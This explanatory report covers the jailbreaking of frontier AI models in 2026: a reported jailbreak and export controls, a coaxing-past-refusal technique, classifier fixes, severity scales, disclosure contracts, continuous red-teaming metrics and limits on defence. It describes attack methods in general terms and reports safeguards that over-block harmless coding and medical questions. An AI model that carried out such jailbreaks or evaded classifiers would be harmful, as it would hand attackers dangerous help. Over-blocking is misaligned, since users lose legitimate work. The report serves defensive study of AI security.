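To test how serious the jailbreak was, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including one of the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. So an attacker would have gained nothing from these particular answers that other models didn't already offer.

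In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris reached a similar conclusion and called the behaviour "the model working as intended". Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer but did not pay for the review. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. They argued that other models could already find code flaws in much the same way, and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders.

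However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same technique might have enabled Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models would miss, which would make it a serious jailbreak even though the first examples were trivial. To rule this out, a tester would have to try the technique on harder code, where the weaker models fail. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published account doesn't describe such a test.

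The published details still favour Anthropic. Nobody has released an example of the technique producing something other models could not, and the officials who described it as far more dangerous gave no public evidence. They may have had classified evidence or reports from the other companies that called the administration, of which there were at least five, according to Axios.

### The new classifier and its cost

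Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor but fixed it anyway. It worked with the government to train a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick then withdrew the controls, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

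Even if only 1% of attempts got through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker would need. It published no block rate for variants of the technique, so outsiders can't tell how far the fix extends beyond the reported behaviour.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so for the tasks in Amazon's report, the fix may have had more effect on which model answered than on what an attacker could learn. The fix would be more useful for harder tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

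The new classifier flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model less useful for defence. That was too pessimistic about a fix, since the reported technique now usually fails, but right about the loss of usefulness. Anthropic itself classifies secure coding and fixing simple flaws as harmless uses that its safeguards aren't meant to block.

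Mythos 5 returned to some users before Fable 5 did, although it has fewer safeguards. The Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use it without a licence and let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Limiting who can use a model can partly replace blocking requests, which helps when the same request could come from an attacker or a defender.

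### Narrowing the biology safeguards

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic started with a broad one and refined it later. The broad classifier also blocked people's questions about their symptoms or laboratory results.

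The update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that define what it should block, and described harmless uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

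Loosening a safeguard can bring back a known jailbreak. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology also blocks many jailbreaks by accident, including some that nobody has studied. A narrower one may let them through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, but it didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the change. A developer making such an update should rerun its old biology jailbreaks, including those that worked only on the model without its classifiers.

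### Pliny the Liberator's claims

Shortly after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Pliny described using several AI agents to write the prompts, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the company's core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* also reports that Anthropic found some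 of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The company reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material.

The spokesperson's definition was narrower than the one Anthropic published a few weeks later in its draft severity scale. The draft counts refusal training as one of Fable 5's safeguards, so talking the model out of a refusal could be a jailbreak even if the classifiers still work. Under this broader definition, Pliny probably did jailbreak Fable 5, at least if the model was supposed to refuse any of the requests it answered. The jailbreak would rank very low on the scale because the answers gave an attacker nothing new. Revealing the system prompt wouldn't count as a jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

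The security expert Schneier (2026) took the opposite view to Anthropic's, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Such disagreements are hard to settle by arguing over the word "jailbreak", so it is more useful to ask which safeguard failed and what the attacker gained.

In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but withheld it. Outsiders can't test a technique they haven't seen, so the claim alone is weak evidence that it works. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's tests that month found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques, but these tests couldn't rule out a new private one. Withholding the details keeps them from criminals, but also from the people who could fix the fault, unless the finder reports them privately.

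### Ranking reports by severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe the severity of the Amazon jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
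| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different ones |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
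| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is public, or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

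Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open fault. This flexibility matters because the scores are added up, so a public, easy technique that helps a little could get the same total as an obscure one that gives expert help.

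Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a large capability gain. Using the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today would provide no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK notes that a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

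A developer therefore has to rescore a jailbreak as conditions change. Its capability gain falls as other tools improve, while its discoverability rises if someone posts it online. Because capability gain is measured relative to other tools, if one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models become less severe on this scale, even though attackers in general have become more dangerous.

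The Amazon case's rating would depend almost entirely on the first axis, capability gain. The technique was simple, so it would presumably score high for ease and discoverability. But if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, the technique added no capability and would be rated CJS-0. If the officials were right that it unlocked Mythos's full abilities, it would be rated near the top of the scale. A shared scale wouldn't have settled this dispute, but both sides would have known from it which test to run.

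Security teams have rated software flaws with a similar system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the CJS draft with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how quickly to act. The CJS draft combines the damage a jailbreak could do and how likely it is to be used into one number. A single number is easier to communicate, but a team deciding what to fix first will still want the four separate scores.

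In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The Forum can also reach developers that Anthropic hadn't named as partners. Its report *The AI Security Landscape* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, and some of their models have been among the easiest to jailbreak.

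Anthropic plans to use its severity scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to disrupt power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### How reporting rules let jailbreaks return

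A severity scale is useful only for jailbreaks the developer knows about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) had programmes for reporting security flaws, those programmes excluded jailbreaks. Google let users mark an answer as unsafe, but the form had no place to describe the jailbreak technique, and users got no acknowledgement.

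If a developer never receives a report of a jailbreak, the flaw stays unfixed, and the next person to find it will seem to have discovered something new. The first finder may publish the jailbreak in frustration, and then anyone can copy it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that someone without a legitimate reporting channel that pays well may prefer to sell the technique. Researchers also face legal risk, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and promises not to prosecute security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

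Researchers must apply, be accepted, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to join the bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its consent. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

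The NDAs can help jailbreaks return. A technique that works on one company's model often works on another's, but researchers who have signed an NDA don't know whether they may warn the second company. Its users may then find or copy the jailbreak months after the first company fixed it. The ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks also makes regressions harder to spot, because outside testers can't openly share an old technique and check whether later models still resist it.

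Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, usually by criteria researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to give a jailbreak a low grade, which can mean nobody fixes it. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has contacts at many developers, but found that they disputed severity, set their own deadlines, and gave no guarantee of acting. The Amazon case shows that a developer can be right to dispute severity. But Anthropic could defend its grade in that case by publicly comparing Fable 5 with other models, and NDAs usually prevent outsiders from checking such comparisons.

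Barton-Cooper and Gleave support these arguments with examples and contract wording, but they don't count the jailbreaks that returned because of these problems. Both work in red-teaming and have had reports ignored or disputed, so they have direct experience but also a stake in the reforms they propose. Their case is strongest on missing reporting channels, since a developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. It is much less clear how often NDAs have stopped someone from warning another developer.

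Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its differences from Anthropic's weapons programme to the pressure that followed the export controls, not to different risks.

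### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary because criminals can use a jailbreak at once if a researcher publishes it before the developer has fixed it. The CJS draft accounts for this by giving the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a few months and publishes it after the developer has fixed it. A safe date is harder to choose for a jailbreak, because a fix may stop the reported prompt but not its variants. The full prompt could still help attackers after the fix, both against the same model and against other companies' models that haven't been fixed. This is a good reason to keep exact prompts and dangerous answers secret for a long time, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the fix took.

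Developers may also worry about lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could later help someone prove negligence, which gives a company a reason not to acknowledge reports. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but it doesn't show that liability is why any particular report went unanswered.

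The Fable 5 order may have given developers another reason to keep quiet about faults in their models. One jailbreak report led to the withdrawal of two models, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But officials also blamed Anthropic for reacting too casually, so other developers may decide that quick, open cooperation is safer. Anthropic took that course afterwards, promising to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them, and to take part in a government clearinghouse for security flaws.

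### Changing how researchers report jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The terms should let them notify governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the criteria for grading jailbreaks, in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let researchers appeal to someone independent.
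- Accept reports all year and for all the most serious harms, instead of running bounties for a month or two on narrow topics.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with other developers, and publish how much they share.

The Frontier Model Forum already has an arrangement for members to share information about threats, so the last change wouldn't require a new organisation. The change would help most against jailbreaks copied from one developer's model to another's, because the second developer could train its model to resist a technique before anyone tried it there.

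In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports from vetted researchers, grade them by one standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to make fixes, and would fund the rewards. Researchers could then publish their work with credit, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on the frequency and severity of jailbreaks and how long each company takes to fix them. If the clearinghouse also retested old reports on new models, these statistics could show for the first time how often jailbreaks return after a fix. CNAS and several other organisations have made overlapping proposals.

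The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps coordinate their fixes, and publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding forever.

The comparison with software is useful but incomplete. A jailbreak may work on one model and fail on another, so the clearinghouse would need access to many models to find out who was affected. It would also hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, some with dangerous answers, which would attract thieves. A deadline long enough for a company that can retrain a classifier in a day could be too short for one that has to retrain its model.

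FLARE-AI is a first version of the reporting system. A group from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released the open-source tool in July 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It passes reports of AI flaws straight to the CERT Coordination Center, so a researcher has somewhere to send a jailbreak when the developer has no channel of its own. The tool is still at an early stage and can't make a company respond if it ignores its safety inbox.

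## Running red-teaming continuously

A developer that waits for outside reports will learn about many jailbreaks only after attackers have used them. In continuous red-teaming, the developer starts a new round of testing whenever certain events occur, adds the findings to a permanent test set, and tracks whether jailbreaks are getting harder to find. OpenAI's 2026 models are a useful example because outsiders tested several of them in succession.

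### What starts a new round

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or more training of an old one | Old jailbreaks may work again | The whole regression suite, then a search for new jailbreaks |
| A new tool or product | The model can do harm by acting as well as by answering | Long tasks with the tool switched on |
| A new or altered safeguard | The change may open a weakness or block harmless work | The same attacks with and without the change |
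| A new level of access for vetted users | Some accounts can get help that others can't | Each type of account separately |
| An outside report | A known fault may be wider than anyone thought | The reported prompt and its variants |
| Several weeks without any of these | Attackers have had time to improve | A fresh search, even though the system is the same |

Model updates need the fullest round of red-teaming because they can improve one aspect of safety while weakening another. The fast version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its GPT-5.1 counterpart when OpenAI attached known jailbreaks to forbidden requests, though OpenAI found, only after investigating, that some of the drop came from grading errors. GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of the most severe biology requests safely without its classifiers, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it also answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from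 91.7%, so OpenAI had accepted or overlooked a small loss of safety while fixing over-refusal. GPT-6 Astra later reached 99.8% on the severe requests and kept most of the improvement on harmless ones.

A new product can need red-teaming as much as a new model does. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's safety document to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works for days gives an attacker many more chances to steer it than a chat does, even if the model's weights are the same.

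Each access level also needs its own tests. OpenAI offers vetted security specialists a less restricted setting called Daybreak Blue. In this setting, Astra wrote a working demonstration of an exploit on 92% of tasks, compared with 2.4% without it. Jailbreak tests of the ordinary product don't measure what someone could do with a stolen Daybreak account.

### Who tests, and what to automate

OpenAI red-teams its models with its own attacker programs, its own staff, private companies and government institutes. Four private companies began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI prefers companies that have worked on several of its launches because they already know its rules and safeguards. But experienced testers may keep returning to methods that worked before, so a developer should give part of each round to newcomers.

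Inside access also lets testers attack one safeguard at a time. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards during the tests, which helps testers see which one failed.

For Astra, OpenAI divided the work into rerunning old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of established attacks, and searching for new methods. Programs can do nearly all of the first two jobs, and a developer can run these programs after every update, however small. Programs are also getting better at the third job. Developers still need people to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, to decide whether two jailbreaks exploit the same fault, and to think of kinds of attack the programs weren't set up to try.

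### Turning a finding into a permanent test

Developers should add a jailbreak to the regression suite when testers reproduce it, before anyone starts on the fix. After the fix, they may no longer be able to measure how often the jailbreak originally worked. OpenAI asks its testers to submit every step of an attack so that its staff can reproduce it. For an agent, this can include hundreds of actions.

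Long conversations are hard to reuse as tests because each of the attacker's messages responds to the model's previous answer, and a new model will answer differently. If the developer replays the old messages word for word, the attack may fail only because the conversation no longer makes sense. The suite should therefore also include a description of the attacker's strategy and, where possible, a program that can carry it out by adapting to the new model's answers.

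The developer also needs a rule for when to close a finding. A sensible rule is to close it once the person who found the jailbreak, or someone with similar skills, has attacked the deployed version and can no longer get the jailbreak or its close variants to work. The test stays in the suite even after the finding is closed.

### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

| Model | What testers found | What OpenAI did | What remained uncertain |
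|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal cybersecurity jailbreak after six hours of work | Updated the safeguards several times | Whether the final version resisted the jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of the institute's tests | Worked to reproduce and mitigate each one | How many similar jailbreaks remained |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No material regressions, but some new jailbreaks | Added mitigations and continued to attack them | How long a skilled outside team would need |
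| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Adjusted what the model refuses | How much of the loss this recovered |

The UK AI Security Institute found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests to agents over several turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI responded with several updates, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from checking how well the final safeguards worked. The public therefore has no outside evidence that the fix succeeded, and under the closing rule above, the finding would have stayed open.

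The institute's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI had used several quite different methods in its automated search, which ran for 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single A100 chip), but the institute still found more jailbreaks. OpenAI promised to continue the automated search after release and to reproduce, mitigate and retest any jailbreak that outsiders reported.

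Cybersecurity was the weak point, perhaps because GPT-5.6's monitoring system was worse at catching high-risk material in that area. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material but only 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity material, so it missed nearly four times as large a share in cybersecurity.

The old cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying result for Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Systematic variations of established attacks also failed, which is better evidence that the programme had dealt with the known faults than the failure of the original prompts alone. The search for new methods still found jailbreaks, so other faults apparently remained.

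On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, refusals rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so the share of attempts that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average to succeed, instead of two or three. That is a large improvement in one layer of defense, though 12 attempts is not many and the choice of prompts put the older model at a disadvantage.

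The four private companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but the criteria had changed since GPT-5.6, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In the GPT-5.6 tests, an attack passed the first screening if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak also had to leave the model able to do the task. The card's section on jailbreak testing gives no result from the UK institute, so the most useful comparison, the same expert team attacking successive models, is available only up to GPT-5.6.

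Two months later, some of the progress was lost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, cites OpenAI as saying that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after seeing jailbreak resistance regress. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness that outside testers caught before release. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had not behaved this way in the equivalent pre-release test. SecureBio reported its first findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. One of them refused every request in the test, and the model went on sale on 17 November.

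Versions with the full safeguards had refused the same requests throughout, so a developer that tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed that one layer had almost stopped working on this task. The jump from rarely refusing to always refusing is also a reason for some suspicion until someone has tested variants of the requests and harmless questions about screening.

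### Measuring progress

The number of jailbreaks found is a poor measure of progress because it goes up when testers work harder. Computing time is also a poor measure because totals are hard to compare. OpenAI reported 200,000 chip hours for one part of its Astra search and 700,000 for GPT-5.6, but the Astra figure counts only the hours used by the model under attack, not by the attackers. OpenAI's newer attackers also achieve more per hour.

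| Measure | Sign of progress | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per universal jailbreak | It rises | Testers may have different skills or access in each round |
| Time from report to verified fix | It falls | Narrow fixes are quick |
| Share of old jailbreaks that work again | It falls | The developer may have trained on the suite |
| Share of new findings that exploit a known fault | It falls | Someone has to decide what counts as the same fault |
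| New weaknesses per fix | It falls | Testers see only the weaknesses they look for |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | It stays level or falls | The sample may leave out specialists, who suffer most |

A developer should read these measures together. For example, blocking exact prompts could shorten the time to fix, but more of the new findings would then exploit known faults.

Expert hours per universal jailbreak is the most informative of the six because it is close to the effort a real attacker would need, but a single measurement is very noisy. If testers are equally likely to succeed in any given hour, however long they have already worked, the times to the first jailbreak on two *equally strong* systems will differ by a factor of three or more half the time, and by a factor of ten or more about 18% of the time. (The chance that one of the two times is at least *c* times the other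 is 2/(1 + *c*).) Real searches are probably somewhat more predictable, but a developer that sees the figure rise from four hours to twelve has still learned very little about whether its system became stronger.

The remedy is to have several testers or teams work separately on each version, with the same access and a fixed definition of success, and to report those who gave up as well as those who succeeded. If three teams each find a jailbreak, after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and a fourth gives up after 60 hours, the average without the fourth team is 20 hours per jailbreak. Including its time doubles the average to 40 hours, because the four teams spent 120 hours finding three jailbreaks.

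### The trend in expert effort

The best evidence that safeguards have improved comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested more than 30 AI systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

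The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The two results are compatible because a safeguard can become much harder to break without becoming unbreakable.

Part of the 40-fold increase comes from the developer blocking public techniques. The expert broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. The later model required a new and complex attack, so the increase doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times as hard. Blocking public techniques is still valuable, because most people who want a jailbreak can copy one but can't invent one. The new attack was also slightly less reliable, succeeding 89% of the time compared with 98% for the earlier one.

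The comparison uses one measurement of each model. By the formula above, two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. A real improvement is more believable because the developers had added layers of safeguards in the meantime.

The improvement was also uneven. In further comparisons, the institute's experts took these times to find a strong universal jailbreak:

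| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The same model can therefore look strong or weak, depending on what the tester asks for. The institute suggests that biology is easier to protect partly because safeguards there interfere with fewer harmless uses. Cybersecurity is much harder in this respect, and the 2026 results fit that explanation. The institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often only hours for each GPT-5.6 jailbreak, so its published cybersecurity results show nothing like the 40-fold rise in biology.

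More capable models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science exam with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Competitors attacked AI agents, so the figure may differ for chatbots. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), whose team does the institute's tests, attributes improvements in robustness to companies' deliberate investment. If that is right, a developer that stops investing can't count on greater capability to make its next model more robust.

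Attackers also improve. Davies reports that each time defenders made progress over two years, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. This improvement also affects measurements of how hard a model is to break. If the same team needs seven hours on two successive models but has become twice as good in between, the second model is twice as hard to break. To separate the team's improvement from the model's, the team can attack the older model again with its current methods.

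### Whether fixes can catch up with faults

Fixes sometimes create weaknesses, so it isn't obvious that the cycle makes progress at all. A simple model shows when it does. Suppose a system has *N* faults, each fix removes one of them, and each fix creates *r* new faults on average. Fixing the original faults creates *rN* more, fixing those creates *r*²*N*, and so on. The total number of fixes is

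*N* + *rN* + *r*²*N* + … = *N*/(1 − *r*)

With 100 faults and *r* = 0.2, the developer needs 125 fixes. The total rises to 200 if *r* is 0.5 and to 1,000 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, every fix replaces one fault with another and the work never ends. Above 1, each round leaves the system with more faults than before. Halving a small *r* therefore saves few fixes, but a developer whose fixes often introduce new faults would gain far more from better fixes than from faster ones.

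Nobody has measured *r* for a commercial AI model, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The mathematical model also leaves out several things that matter in practice.

Fixing a whole class of jailbreaks at once helps more than the formula suggests. If each fix removes five related faults instead of one, the same 100 faults need only about 21 fixes, because each fix reduces the total by a net 4.8. A fix that stops only one wording may remove no fault, in which case any new weakness it creates leaves the model with more faults than before.

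Model updates, new products and new attack methods also add faults. Suppose they add 10 a month. With *r* = 0.2 and one fault removed per fix, the developer has to complete 12.5 fixes a month to keep the total from growing. A company that releases a flagship model every two or three months, as OpenAI did in the second half of 2026, may never fix them all.

The formula also treats all faults as equally serious and equally easy to find. Testers tend to find the common ones first, so each later fix takes more searching, and the rarest may stay hidden until an attacker finds them. The number of remaining faults therefore matters less than how long it takes to find a serious one. For example, a system with 50 faults that each take a month to find is safer than one with five that each take an hour.

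### Cost and false confidence

Small developers can fairly object that continuous testing is expensive. If renting an A100 chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 would have cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million. A company launching a flagship product can afford that, but most university groups can't, and skilled testers may be harder to get than chips.

A red-teaming programme that responds to every finding by blocking more will also gradually make the product worse for users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Because some of the blocked activity is legitimate, OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

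Continuous red-teaming is easiest to justify for the most serious harms, where a single successful jailbreak could be disastrous. For lesser harms, a developer can rerun old jailbreaks automatically and save human testers for major changes. Smaller companies could share test suites, though a suite loses its value as a test if many developers train on it.

A more worrying objection is that a busy programme can reassure people without making them safer. A team that reruns a thousand old attacks every week will build up a long record of passed tests, even if a new attack would work. Zero findings from four companies is also weaker evidence than it sounds if the criteria for a finding were strict and the testers had worked on the same product for years.

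This is a reason to choose measures that can get worse, and to publish them when they do. OpenAI's disclosure that jailbreak resistance had fallen in GPT-6.2 is encouraging. The institute's statement that it expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 was more useful than another clean result would have been. False confidence is most likely when the developer chooses the testers, defines success and decides what to publish, so at least one outside team should be free to report how many hours it spent and what it found.

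### The theoretical limit

Some researchers doubt that this kind of work can ever succeed completely. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has some chance of producing.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The badly behaved part may start with a tiny share, but each sentence of a prompt that fits it better than it fits the well-behaved part raises that share, just as evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. Suppose the odds start at one in a million and each sentence doubles them. After 20 sentences they are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If training made the badly behaved part a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

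The proof gives good reason to doubt that refusal training alone will eliminate jailbreaks. But it assumes that the two parts are distinguishable enough for a prompt to favour one, which may not hold for every behaviour. It also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, and doesn't establish how quickly anyone can find it. The institute broke both models in its 40-fold comparison, but one took minutes and the other most of a working day.

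The theorem also covers only a model on its own. A developer can add a separate classifier to block prompts or answers, limit the length of conversations, or ban an account after repeated jailbreak attempts. None of these defenses is perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them without being noticed, and the proof doesn't cover that problem.

### Models that nobody can recall

The cycle of red-teaming and fixing depends on the developer being able to change the system people use, so open-weight models are its clearest limit. Later fixes can't reach copies already in circulation, as with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Anyone who has the weights can also switch off any separate monitor and cheaply train the model to stop refusing.

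For these models, most of the testing has to happen before release and should include attackers who can alter the weights. The institute describes early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones. A jailbreak can't recover knowledge the model never had. But the institute considers it unclear how precisely this filtering works in practice, and it would be especially difficult in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

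Open-weight models also weaken the case for protecting closed ones, because a blocked attacker can switch to an open model once it is good enough. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. On that estimate, even a perfect safeguard on the best closed model would delay attackers by little more than half a year.

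The AI Security Institute argues that such a delay is still worth having because defenders can use it to repair software, prepare for new kinds of attack and put rules in place. This is convincing where defenders can act within months, as they can with many software flaws, but less so for biological weapons, since a country can't build new vaccine factories or set up disease monitoring in half a year.

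### When testing should delay a release

A continuous red-teaming programme has little effect if its findings can never stop a launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections against hacking by users and by the model itself.

Anthropic went further in November, announcing that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published three weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, and said that no incident had prompted it. The pause doesn't remove jailbreaks from models already on sale, but it prevents a more capable model from reaching the public with filters the company considers inadequate.

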